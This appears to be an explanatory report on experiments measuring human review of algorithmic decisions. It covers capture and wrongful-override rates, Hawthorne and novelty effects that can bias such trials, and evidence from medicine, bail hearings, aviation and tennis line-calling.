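# Reviewer awareness, novelty and observation effects in experiments on human review of algorithmic decisions

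## What does a human-review experiment measure, and why does it matter that reviewers know about it?

Human review of an algorithmic decision means that a person checks an algorithm's output on a case, and can change it, before it takes effect. Endoscopists do this when software labels a polyp on the screen during a colonoscopy, child-welfare hotline staff when a risk score suggests which calls to investigate, and judges when a formula recommends cash bail. The alternative is automated-only processing, where the output takes effect without a person checking it.

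Human review of algorithmic decisions takes time and money, and reviewers make mistakes of their own, so anyone who uses it has reason to ask how many errors the reviewers remove. An experiment can measure this, but the reviewers in it usually know that someone is studying them, and the system they check is often new to them. If either fact makes them check more carefully than they will a year later, the experiment will overstate the quality of review the public will get.

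### The basic trial

A researcher runs the algorithm on a stream of cases and randomly assigns each case to one of two arms. In one arm, a reviewer sees the algorithm's output and can change it. In the other, the output becomes the final decision. Someone then establishes the right answer for each case, and the researcher counts the wrong final decisions in each arm. Because assignment is random, both arms have about the same share of hard cases, and the algorithm is wrong about equally often in both. A difference in final errors that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the reviewers.

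*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024) describes a real trial close to this form. The software alone classified very small polyps in 238 patients, and in another 229 the endoscopist classified them after seeing the software's answer. Judged against pathology, the software alone classified 77.2% of polyps correctly (confidence interval 69.7 to 84.7) and the endoscopists 72.1% (65.5 to 78.6). The intervals overlap a good deal, so the gap may be chance, and the trial detected no gain in accuracy from human review. On a secondary measure, how soon the patient should return for another colonoscopy, the software alone matched the pathology-based answer in 91.5% of cases and the endoscopists in 82.1%, a statistically significant difference.

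### What review is worth per case

Reviewers correct some wrong outputs and introduce errors into some right ones, so a single difference in error totals shows only the net effect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a framework for software that reads financial documents, separates these effects by listing four possible outcomes of review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unresolved case up for adjudication.

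Two rates summarise most of what a human-review experiment measures. The capture rate, c, is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The wrongful-override rate, f, is the share of its right outputs that reviewers change. Researchers who borrow from signal-detection theory, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), call much the same measures the "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate".

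Let e be the algorithm's error rate. Without review, a fraction e of decisions are wrong. With review, the wrong decisions are the errors that reviewers missed, e·(1 − c), plus the ones they introduced, (1 − e)·f. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the net value of review per case:

e·c − (1 − e)·f

Take 10,000 cases, an algorithm that is wrong on 5% of them, a capture rate of 60% and a wrongful-override rate of 2%.

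| Algorithm's output | Cases | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer leaves it | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 300 (corrected) | 200 | 200 |
| Right | 9,500 | 190 (spoiled) | 9,310 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 490 | 9,510 | 390 |

Reviewers correct 300 errors and create 190, a net reduction of 110 that lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. Someone who looked only at the capture rate would have expected an error rate of 2%.

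At a 5% error rate, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. In 10,000 cases, each percentage point of capture removes 5 errors, and each percentage point of wrongful override adds 95. Review therefore reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At f = 2%, that means a capture rate above 38%. *Beyond Accuracy*, which used language models in place of human overseers, illustrates its terms with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. At the same 5% error rate, such a reviewer would fix 495 errors in 10,000 cases and create 5,510.

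The formula gives every error the same weight. This is a simplification, because holding someone in jail for no reason and releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime are different harms, and an agency may want to weight them differently.

A capture rate also needs the right denominator, and published figures often use a different one. Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, followed 754 small polyps that endoscopists classified with software help. When the software called a polyp hyperplastic (a mostly harmless type) and the endoscopist accepted that, the call was wrong 31.3% of the time. This does not mean the capture rate was 68.7%, because 31.3% is a share of the accepted calls, while a capture rate is a share of all the wrong calls, including those the endoscopist rejected. Rejecting a wrong output is also not enough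 to count as capture when there are more than two possible answers. These endoscopists chose among three types of polyp, so they could replace one wrong label with another.

### Settled behaviour and behaviour in a trial

The capture and wrongful-override rates describe reviewers under the conditions of a particular trial, but an agency needs to know how they behave in the steady state, once the system is routine and no study is running. Behaviour in a trial can differ from the steady state because of two effects. An observation effect, often called the Hawthorne effect, is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being watched or studied. A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a system or task is new and that fades with exposure.

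Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how users' behaviour changes with repeated exposure to the algorithm. They point out that ignoring these changes can cause error in either direction, because reviewers may scrutinize a system less as they grow used to it, or may learn where it tends to go wrong.

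### Who can be blinded

The standard remedy for reactions of this kind in trials is blinding, which means keeping someone from knowing which arm a case belongs to. In a trial of human review, one might try to blind the person the decision is about, the reviewer, the outcome assessor or the analyst.

It is often easy to blind the person a decision is about. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score for a random subset of first bail hearings. They call the design "single-blinded" because the arrestee does not know whether the judge had the score. This matters because the researchers later measure whether he returned to court and whether he committed a new crime. If the judge told him about the score and that changed his behaviour, the trial would no longer isolate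 the effect of the judge's decision.

The outcome assessor is the person or panel that judges, for the trial, whether each final decision was right. A pathologist with a tissue sample does not need to know who or what classified the polyp. The analyst can work from a file that labels the arms A and B, as long as it has no column of reviewers' edits, which would reveal which arm was which. COLO-DETECT, a trial of polyp-detection software at 12 National Health Service hospitals in England, followed the usual pattern. According to the medical news site MDedge, the organisers masked the histopathologists, the statisticians and the co-chief investigators, while the recruiting staff, the patients and the colonoscopists knew the allocation.

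Blinding mostly fails for reviewers. A drug company can give control patients a pill that looks like the real one. But in a trial that compares human review with automated-only processing, the reviewer's own work is the treatment, so a reviewer who can see a case and change the decision knows which arm the case is in. An employer might still conceal that a study is taking place, but that is different from concealing which arm a case is in, and harder to justify.

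The four-way list also shows that the word "blinded" in a trial's title can leave unclear who was blinded. Wang and Baiocchi note that in trials of algorithmic assistance, the person who gets the assistance is often not the person on whom the researchers measure the outcome. A trial can therefore blind every patient or arrestee without blinding the reviewer whose carefulness is in question.

### Why randomization does not remove the observation effect

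If reviewers know about the trial and take extra care, randomization may not remove the effect of that care. Subtracting one arm from the other cancels the effect only if it is the same in both arms, which depends on who is working in each.

Consider a trial with working humans in both, such as the one in Dane County, where a judge decided every case and chance settled only whether the score was on the table. Write B₀ for the judge's routine error rate without the score and B₁ for the routine error rate with it. Suppose that being studied lowers these by d₀ and d₁. The trial then estimates

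(B₀ − d₀) − (B₁ − d₁) = (B₀ − B₁) + (d₁ − d₀)

The first bracket on the right is the effect the researchers want to measure. The second is the distortion, which is only the difference between the observation effect with the score and the observation effect without it. If being observed makes the judge equally more careful in both cases, the distortion is zero.

Randomization may not remove the effect of being observed entirely, because a judge who is already concentrating hard under observation may have less to gain from a score. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, call this a ceiling effect, in which the more measurement stimulates a behaviour, the less room the intervention has to stimulate it further. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, object more generally to the assumption that the effects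 of taking part and the effects of the treatment simply add up, and argue that randomization does not fully prevent the resulting bias. Their paper is a discussion article that offers hypotheses, so it shows that this bias is possible but does not establish its size.

Now replace the first arm with automated-only processing. Its error rate is e, and nobody in it can become more careful. Software that labels 5% of cases wrongly does so whether or not a researcher is counting. So d₀ is zero, and the trial estimates

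(e − B₁) + d₁

The estimate includes the whole observation effect because nothing in the other arm offsets it. Randomization makes the cases in the two arms alike, but it doesn't control what happens to the reviewers in one arm after the cases arrive. A larger trial doesn't help either, since more cases only narrow the uncertainty around a biased estimate.

French and colleagues advise trialists to use identical measurement protocols in all arms, and warn that bias grows with the disparity between arms. They also warn that people who deliver an intervention may follow its protocol more closely when someone records their work. But in a human-review experiment, a researcher can log both arms identically and still, in effect, observe only one.

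In terms of the earlier formula, d₁ equals e·Δc − (1 − e)·Δf, where Δc and Δf are the changes in capture and wrongful override that observation causes. This distortion can be negative, because a reviewer who wants to look diligent may change more outputs of every kind, and at a 5% error rate one extra point of wrongful override cancels 19 extra points of capture. It is plausible that reviewers do better when watched, but that is still a guess.

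Real trials also don't fit the two equations exactly. In the polyp trial, an endoscopist steered the camera even for patients whose diagnosis came from the software alone. Extra care with the camera could therefore have helped both arms, while extra care over the diagnosis was possible only in the arm where an endoscopist took part in it.

The same asymmetry can arise in studies without an automated-only arm. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate bounds on how the risk score would have performed alone, and conclude that it would have misclassified more arrestees than the judge did, both for failure to appear in court and for new violent crime. Being in a trial could have changed the judge's decisions but not the score. Their results give no sign that the judge decided more carefully because of the trial, but if he did, the gap overstates his usual advantage over the score.

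How much this matters depends on the size of d₁. French and colleagues think that bias from reactions to measurement is often small enough to ignore. But their evidence comes from health behaviour, such as people walking more when they wear a pedometer, so it is weak evidence about people checking software. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) reviewed observation effects in general in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* and found only nineteen studies designed to look for one.

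### Why policy depends on the answer

Lawmakers in many countries accept algorithmic decisions only if a human reviews them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Another fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Lawmakers have continued to rely on human oversight, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the safeguard on which every regime depends.

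Green thinks the safeguard mostly does not work. On his reading of the research, people defer to automated advice when it is wrong (automation bias) and tend to override it when it is right, so a review requirement helps justify bad systems. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare hotline staff using a risk score in their actual work were less likely to follow it when it misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Green cites this study alongside findings that point the other way.

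The two sides disagree about c and f in the steady state. Green wants agencies to settle such questions by experiment before they adopt an algorithm, testing first laypeople and then practitioners in a laboratory. This is a sensible demand, and when he made it he found no policy that imposed it. But laboratory experiments are the most exposed to the problem above, since everyone in them knows about the study and nobody has used the system for a year. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring their reviewers after adoption, partly because judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time. An agency that ran only the experiment would base its policy on how people review when they are new to the system and know they are being studied.

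## Do people work more carefully when they know they are being studied?

Often they do, but the size of the effect varies too much between tasks for any single figure to apply to human review. Studies comparing the same kind of work with and without a known observer have found differences from zero to about 40 percentage points. Most of these studies were in health care and none involved checking an algorithm, so they bear on human review only by analogy. They are most useful for judging how long the extra care lasts and what sustains it.

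### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The Hawthorne effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone-equipment factory in Cicero, near Chicago. In 1924 the National Research Council began a study there to find out whether better lighting made workers more productive. Levitt and List (2009) reconstruct the study in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* Engineers raised and lowered the artificial light in three departments and recorded the output of women who assembled relays (the switches in a telephone exchange) or wound coils of wire. At the start of each period, they told the workers what had changed. In the last phase, they moved one group to a room with blacked-out windows, cut the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, and kept it there for one day.

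More experiments followed until 1932. In the best known, the company moved a small group of women into a separate room to assemble relays while researchers varied their rest breaks and hours. Elton Mayo, an academic consultant on the project, published an account in 1933, and readers concluded from it that people produce more when they know they are being studied. A methodology textbook named the idea in 1953. Later textbooks reported that output at Hawthorne had risen after every change in the lighting, even when the researchers went back to poor light.

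Levitt and List found the lighting data, which experts thought had been destroyed, in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Nobody had analysed them statistically before. The data do not fit the textbook story. Output jumped on days when the engineers changed the light, but they made every change on a Monday, because the plant closed only on Sundays. Output jumped in the same way on Mondays when the light stayed the same, because Saturday's output was always very low. After controlling for the day of the week, the weather, holidays and similar factors, Levitt and List found no significant response to a lighting change on the day itself or the day after.

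They also looked for a slower effect. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, while output per worker in the whole plant was rising by 1.4% a year. It slipped back when the experiments stopped for the summer. At least part of this pattern was seasonal, although on its own it looks like an observation effect. When the engineers resumed the experiments in only one room, output rose substantially in the other rooms as well, and the following summer it fell in all three.

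Across all periods, Levitt and List estimated that output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began. This gain disappeared when they compared output only within the same room, month and year. It could have been a slow effect of being studied, or output in the experimental room could have been rising for some other reason, and they leave open which it was. They conclude that the familiar descriptions are "entirely fictional", but they see hints of a subtler effect. For example, workers responded slightly more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to changes in daylight.

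Levitt and List found little support for the effect in daily records from the relay experiments either. Those experiments were a poor test anyway, because so much changed at once. In *The Hawthorne Effect*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) list other possible causes of the higher output, including attention from managers, rest breaks, changes in who took part, and fear of losing a job in the Depression.

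The failure of the original story removes the most famous reason for assuming observation effects are large, but it does not settle whether they exist.

### One name for several things

Researchers kept the term "Hawthorne effect" and used it loosely. McCambridge and colleagues think they most often use it to explain an unexpected result after the fact, particularly a disappointing one. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* begins with an example from its researchers' own work, a French trial with 10,597 patients that tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. They found no difference between the two groups, but vaccination had risen by about 3% in both, in a year when it fell by 2.4% across the district. They wondered whether taking part in a trial had caused the rise. It may have, but the trial could not test this because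 both groups took part.

McCambridge and colleagues reviewed only studies designed to measure how being studied affects behavior. They pooled the fourteen that had a yes-or-no outcome and found an odds ratio of 1.17 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would do something unobserved, that ratio means about 54% would do it when studied. The five randomized trials among the fourteen gave a smaller odds ratio, 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which is compatible with no effect.

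McCambridge and colleagues rightly warn against relying on the average. They estimated that 93% of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance. This is unsurprising, since one study tested whether an interview before an election made Swedes more likely to vote, and another whether mothers of newborns breast-fed for longer if they were taking part in a study. They conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and want researchers who use the term to say what they mean by it. They suggest "research participation effects" as a starting point.

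Studies of professionals doing skilled work are the closest to human review, and their results are split. Those that compared the same sort of work with and without an observer mostly found better practice under observation. In one, intensive-care staff used hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse was watching covertly, and on 45% after they learned that observation was taking place. In another, paediatricians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 46% of the viral cases they saw unobserved and in 17% of those that researchers recorded. The 46% came partly from medical records and the 17% from direct observation, so some of that gap may come from the difference in measurement.

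But McCambridge and colleagues also found three controlled studies of health professionals, none of which showed an effect. In one, general practitioners who went through case reviews with researchers and those who did not both prescribed antibiotics for cellulitis, a skin infection, in 42% of cases. The controlled studies were mostly small, and some probably did little to make doctors feel observed, so I would not read them as proof that the effect is absent in professionals. They do make the larger before-and-after figures look less secure.

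The effect of observation may also depend on how much a task relies on effort. Obstetricians in a hospital birth unit estimated the weight of unborn babies to within 10% of the birth weight in 67.9% of cases in an earlier period, and in 68.5% when they knew that someone was studying their accuracy. Doctors can wash their hands more often by deciding to, but trying harder may add little to a skilled estimate. Human review takes both effort and skill, because a reviewer has to look closely at a case and then judge it correctly. Observation could make reviewers look more closely without improving their judgment.

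A trial of scientific peer review comes closer still, because its participants checked other people's work. In the trial, described by van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) in *Effect of Blinding and Unmasking on the Quality of Peer Review*, the *British Medical Journal* randomized 527 consecutive manuscripts into three groups and sent each one to two reviewers. McCambridge and colleagues, who cover the team's 1998 report, note that some reviewers did not know about the study. The team found no evidence that reviewers who knew wrote better or worse reviews than those who did not. One possible reason is that peer reviewers always expect an editor to read their reviews, so the study added little scrutiny.

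### The doctors of Arusha

To measure how an observer changes people's behavior, a researcher needs to know how they behave unobserved, and finding that out usually requires an observer. Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu got around this problem in the Arusha region of Tanzania by asking patients about their consultations.

In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (Leonard and Masatu 2008), a doctor from the research team sat in on outpatient consultations and filled in a checklist of the questions and examinations that Tanzanian protocol requires, such as asking how long the patient had been ill or taking a temperature. The team also used the checklist to interview patients who had just left the consulting room. These interviews did not require an observer in the room, so they could include patients seen before the team arrived. The team interviewed 320 patients at 11 facilities,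 211 of whom had seen one of the 12 observed doctors. For each of these doctors, the team had on average 6 consultations from before it arrived and 11 from after.

Patients forget things, so the method depends on how well their answers match the observer's. In a review of this literature on the World Bank's blog, Gokul and a colleague put the agreement at about 70% of items. Ordinary forgetting would make a real change in the doctor's behaviour harder to detect. Patients' answers could suggest a change that hadn't happened only if patients remembered more, or answered more generously, when a second doctor had been in the room.

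*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) reports that the quality of care described by patients was steady before the research team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it did, and then fell steadily. Between the 10th and 15th consultations, it began to resemble its earlier level. The steadiness beforehand is evidence against the idea that the later decline was just due to doctors getting tired. In their 2008 paper, Leonard and Masatu estimate that the average doctor carried out about 50% of the recommended steps, and 10 percentage points more when the team first arrived. The doctors could do more with the same training and the same kind of patient, but the improvement faded while the observer was still present.

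Leonard and Masatu think the observer mattered because he was a fellow doctor, who could tell good practice from bad. But he gave no feedback, and the doctors had no direct reason to impress him, so the pressure wore off.

Most doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the team arrived to observe them. Doctors at one organisation, which was already suspected of selling patients unnecessary tests, ordered significantly fewer and then let the number rise again. Leonard and Masatu infer that observed doctors move towards what they believe to be professional practice, whether that means doing more or less. If reviewers of algorithms behave in the same way, being observed will make them override more if they think a good reviewer is sceptical, and less if they think a good reviewer trusts a tested system.

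Some organisations showed almost no gap in quality between a doctor's first, closely observed consultations and the later ones. Leonard and Masatu attribute this to doctors there already working under scrutiny and close to their best, which left little room for an observer to improve them. Supervision elsewhere could be thin. One doctor told them that his supervisor typically stayed in the car during visits and had the logbooks brought out to sign. The size of an observation effect therefore depends partly on how little people's work is normally checked.

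### A gap that did not close

The Arusha doctors got used to their observer within a dozen or so patients, but hospital staff in Taiwan seem not to have got used to theirs even after several years.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared overt and covert observation of staff at a teaching hospital in Kaohsiung between October 2012 and December 2013. The overt observers were mostly nurses, and staff knew they were being observed. The covert observers were mostly medical students on rotation, who memorised what they saw as a short code and wrote it down later. The researchers matched 3,047 overt observations one to one with covert ones by occupation, department, location and time of day. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that called for it when observed overtly and 55% when observed covertly, a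 difference of 24 points before rounding.

| Group | Overt observation | Covert observation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| Intensive care units | 81% | 69% | 11 |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% | 41 |

In the overt figures, nurses clean their hands much more reliably than physicians do, but in the covert figures physicians are slightly ahead. Observation therefore changed the ranking of the two groups as well as the overall level, and Wu and colleagues argue that a hospital should not use overt figures to compare occupations or wards. An agency that used a trial to decide which of its offices reviews best would have the same problem.

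One weakness of the design is that the two groups of observers were different kinds of people. Nurse observers may have put more pressure on fellow nurses than on physicians, or scored them more kindly. Physicians accompanied by a student may have behaved better even when they did not know that the student was counting. All the observers had nearly identical training and passed the same kind of test, but that would not remove these effects.

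Gokul and her colleague describe a hospital study in which an electronic system counted every use of a hand-sanitiser dispenser, whether or not auditors were there, and tracked where the auditors were. In the week before the auditors came, staff used dispensers 1.07 times an hour. During the audits, they used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour and those out of sight 1.48 times, so most of the increase was at dispensers the auditor could see.

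The Kaohsiung hospital had routinely used overt observation since 2009, but its staff still behaved very differently under it three or four years later. This is probably because an observer might stay for as little as 20 minutes, too short a time for staff to forget about him, and the next visit started the process again. The Arusha team, by contrast, stayed in the room. A trial that logs every decision for months is more like Arusha in this respect, while an agency that sends in an auditor from time to time is more like Kaohsiung.

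### Interviewers at the door

Observation has much less effect when it is more remote. Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, studied 18 health facilities in northern Tanzania that were taking part in a trial of training in malaria testing. On two randomly chosen days a week, a local person with two days' training told staff they were there and interviewed patients as they left. The researchers compared health workers' register entries on interview days with those on other days, across 19,579 consultations.

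Health workers recorded a malaria test result for 20.6% of patients on interview days and 18.4% on other days. When the test was negative, they still prescribed a malaria drug to 8.4% of patients on interview days and 9.8% on other days. When there was no test result, they prescribed one to 2.4% and 2.6%. All three differences point towards better practice on interview days, but none was statistically significant after adjustment.

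Leurent and colleagues also expected any effect to fade over the year as staff got used to the interviews. For the recording of test results, the odds ratio for interview days instead went from 1.20 in the first period to 0.76 in the middle one and 1.62 in the last, a pattern they could not explain. The other two outcomes showed no clear trend.

These small differences may slightly understate the effect, because the health workers knew that they were in a trial and that researchers would photograph their registers, so they may have taken extra care every day. The registers also record what people wrote, which is not always what they did. Still, the contrast with Arusha fits Leonard and Masatu's explanation. The interviewers were not health professionals, they stayed outside the consulting room, and the research team had promised the staff that no supervisor would see results for individuals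 or facilities.

### Changes that outlast the observer

A burst of effort ends when the observer leaves or people stop noticing they are being watched. But being measured can also teach people something, and what they learn could last.

McCarney and colleagues tested the effect of measurement itself within a trial of ginkgo for dementia. They randomized 176 people to intensive follow-up, with full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months, or minimal follow-up, with a short assessment at the start and a full one at six months. At six months, the intensive group scored about 2 points better on a 70-point cognition test (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). The ginkgo had no detectable effect. They note that trials of standard dementia drugs have found effects similar in size to the difference between the follow-up groups.

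The researchers doubt that taking part in a study improved anyone's cognition, and think that the difference reflects either an observation effect or practice at the test. They tried to limit practice by changing the word lists at each visit, but could not rule it out. The intensive group also rated its own quality of life 1.4 points lower on a scale from 13 to 52, while carers saw no difference between the groups. Frequent visits may have lowered these ratings by making people more aware of their illness.

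Evidence of longer-lasting effects is limited. Only two of the studies that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed found effects beyond six months, and both had assessed people repeatedly beforehand and relied on self-reported behaviour. In one, students who had filled in a questionnaire about their drinking did not differ from other students at six months, but did on three of seven measures at twelve months. Other effects shrank over time. For example, people who received a questionnaire with a bowel-cancer screening kit were more likely to use the kit within six weeks (54.4% against 51.9%), but by six months the gap was smaller and no longer significant.

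### Which reactions should fade?

According to McCambridge and colleagues, the usual explanation of the Hawthorne effect is that people who know they are being observed form a view of what the researcher expects and conform to it. They point out that this explanation fits many of the studies that found an effect and many that found none, and that the studies were not designed to test it. Several mechanisms are probably at work, and some should last longer than others.

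One is attention. A new observer reminds people of a standard they already know how to meet, and they make an effort to meet it. The effort is tiring, and they have little reason to keep it up if the observer's presence has no consequences. This reaction should fade quickly, as it seems to have done in Arusha, and return when a new observer appears. Gokul and her colleague had heard from education researchers that teachers return to normal within a day or so after a camera is put in their classroom, though that is hearsay.

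Fear of consequences should last as long as people believe in the consequences, even without an observer present. In one study that Gokul and her colleague describe, paramedics received written notice of an upcoming audit, and the rate of incomplete reports fell by 20%. Leurent and colleagues expect larger effects wherever health workers think a study could bring them a reward or a sanction. Because it can last, fear is the harder mechanism to handle in a trial of human review. If reviewers believe the results will affect their jobs, they may check carefully until the last day and then relax. A researcher would see a steady capture rate throughout the trial and could easily assume it would continue afterward. But if the agency keeps checking its reviewers in the same way after the trial, the fear is part of normal working conditions and its effect needs no correction.

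Some people try to work out what the researcher wants and behave accordingly. There is little reason for this to fade, because it depends on what people believe about the study, not on how new it is, and they may become surer of their guess as the study goes on. It can push the results either way. A reviewer who thinks the trial is meant to prove the worth of human judgment has a reason to override often, and one who thinks management wants to automate the job might do the same from a different motive. The evidence that people behave like this is mixed. Leurent and colleagues looked for signs that health workers who had received extra training took more care on interview days to please the investigators, and found none. The paediatricians who prescribed fewer antibiotics when recorded had agreed to a study of communication, so they were probably not trying to please someone interested in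 antibiotics.

Learning from being measured should fade least. McCarney and colleagues quote a definition of the Hawthorne effect by the psychologist H. M. Parsons, who attributed it to the consequences of people's performance. He argued that the relay workers could see counts of their own output and adjusted to them. People can also learn from being asked questions. In a small online trial, 11 of 123 men who filled in a questionnaire about prostate-cancer testing went on to have the test, compared with 2 of 126 who did not fill it in. McCambridge and colleagues suggest that such questions may prompt people to think about something for the first time. A reviewer who finds out during a trial which of her overrides were wrong may keep reviewing better after it ends. The trial would then have measured a real and lasting improvement for that reviewer, but its result would still mislead an agency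 that planned to hire new reviewers and give them no feedback.

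## Does being watched change how people check an algorithm's output?

Yes, but it can change which mistakes people make without reducing the number. In several experiments, people who had to answer for their work with an automated aid missed fewer of its errors. In others, this accountability made no difference. Radiologists who believed the algorithm's answer would stay on file were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong.

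An employer can watch a reviewer by recording the algorithm's output next to her decision, holding her responsible for the result, or having someone overturn her when she is wrong. All of this can happen in an ordinary job with no researcher present, while a study might only count her decisions. Evidence about recording, responsibility or correction therefore does not necessarily show how being in a study affects reviewers.

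### Holding people responsible

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In one experiment, students handled 100 events in a simplified flight task. Some had an aid that failed to flag six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always right. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive faith in it does not explain these errors.

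Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether accountability reduces these errors. It reduced both kinds, according to Wilkins's 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Wilkins also notes that in earlier experiments of this sort the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed present throughout. Few workplaces could sustain that, and an authority figure also makes people more compliant.

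*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 undergraduates, who identified targets in a simulated combat task using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among students who were accountable for their performance.

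Accountability affected airline pilots less than students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots experienced in highly automated cockpits flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported the same link among students and pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. But feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter may add little to the accountability they already feel. If so, the student experiments probably overstate the effect of accountability on professional reviewers.

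Researchers have also varied how much responsibility the human carries. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, they made a diagnosis, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could then revise. In three of the four groups, physicians first read a statement dividing responsibility between themselves and the AI's developers.

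| Group (24 physicians each) | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Only the reminder improved accuracy. Full responsibility did not help, and sharing responsibility equally left physicians significantly worse at judging how far to trust their own answers. Equal sharing may also have made them less accurate, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.07).

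Physicians in the last two groups revised their diagnoses more often than those in the first two, yet one of these groups had the best results and the other had the worst. The reminder appeared when a physician had to choose between her own answer and the AI's, so it may simply have prompted her to look again, regardless of who was to blame for a mistake. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and they warn that such reminders could become less effective as people tire of them. They report only total accuracy, so their results do not show how often physicians caught wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice.

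### Correcting tennis umpires in public

Correction differs from responsibility because it changes the outcome as well as the reviewer's reputation. The best evidence on how it affects people's decisions comes from professional tennis, where the umpire decides first and an algorithm can overrule her, the reverse of human review.

In March 2006, the men's professional tennis tour began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, settled each challenge, and a large screen showed the result to the whole stadium. Umpires already worked in front of crowds and television cameras, and broadcasters already used Hawk-Eye replays to show their errors, but now a player could have a call reversed on the spot.

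*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares umpires' accuracy in 109 men's singles matches without challenges and 589 with them. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. The researchers also reconstructed the umpires' original calls, so they could count mistakes that nobody challenged. Most mistakes went unchallenged. Players' challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls near the line and 22% of wrong "out" calls.

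Once players could challenge calls, umpires called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Taken alone, the second change could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two sides of the line was statistically significant. When Almog and colleagues restricted the comparison to tournaments with matches in both periods, the contrast shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15).

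With challenges, the rate of wrong calls on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, from a starting level of about 14%, but the difference was not significant. On this measure, knowing that Hawk-Eye could catch their mistakes did not make umpires careless, but it did not clearly make them more accurate either. On the hardest calls, serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

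Umpires probably shifted toward calling balls in because a wrong "out" call was harder to put right. When Hawk-Eye showed that a ball called in was actually out, the point was usually settled. A wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could start another argument. A leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Within matches, umpires also became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and this change was larger after a wrong "out" call. That comparison is only suggestive, because players choose which calls to challenge.

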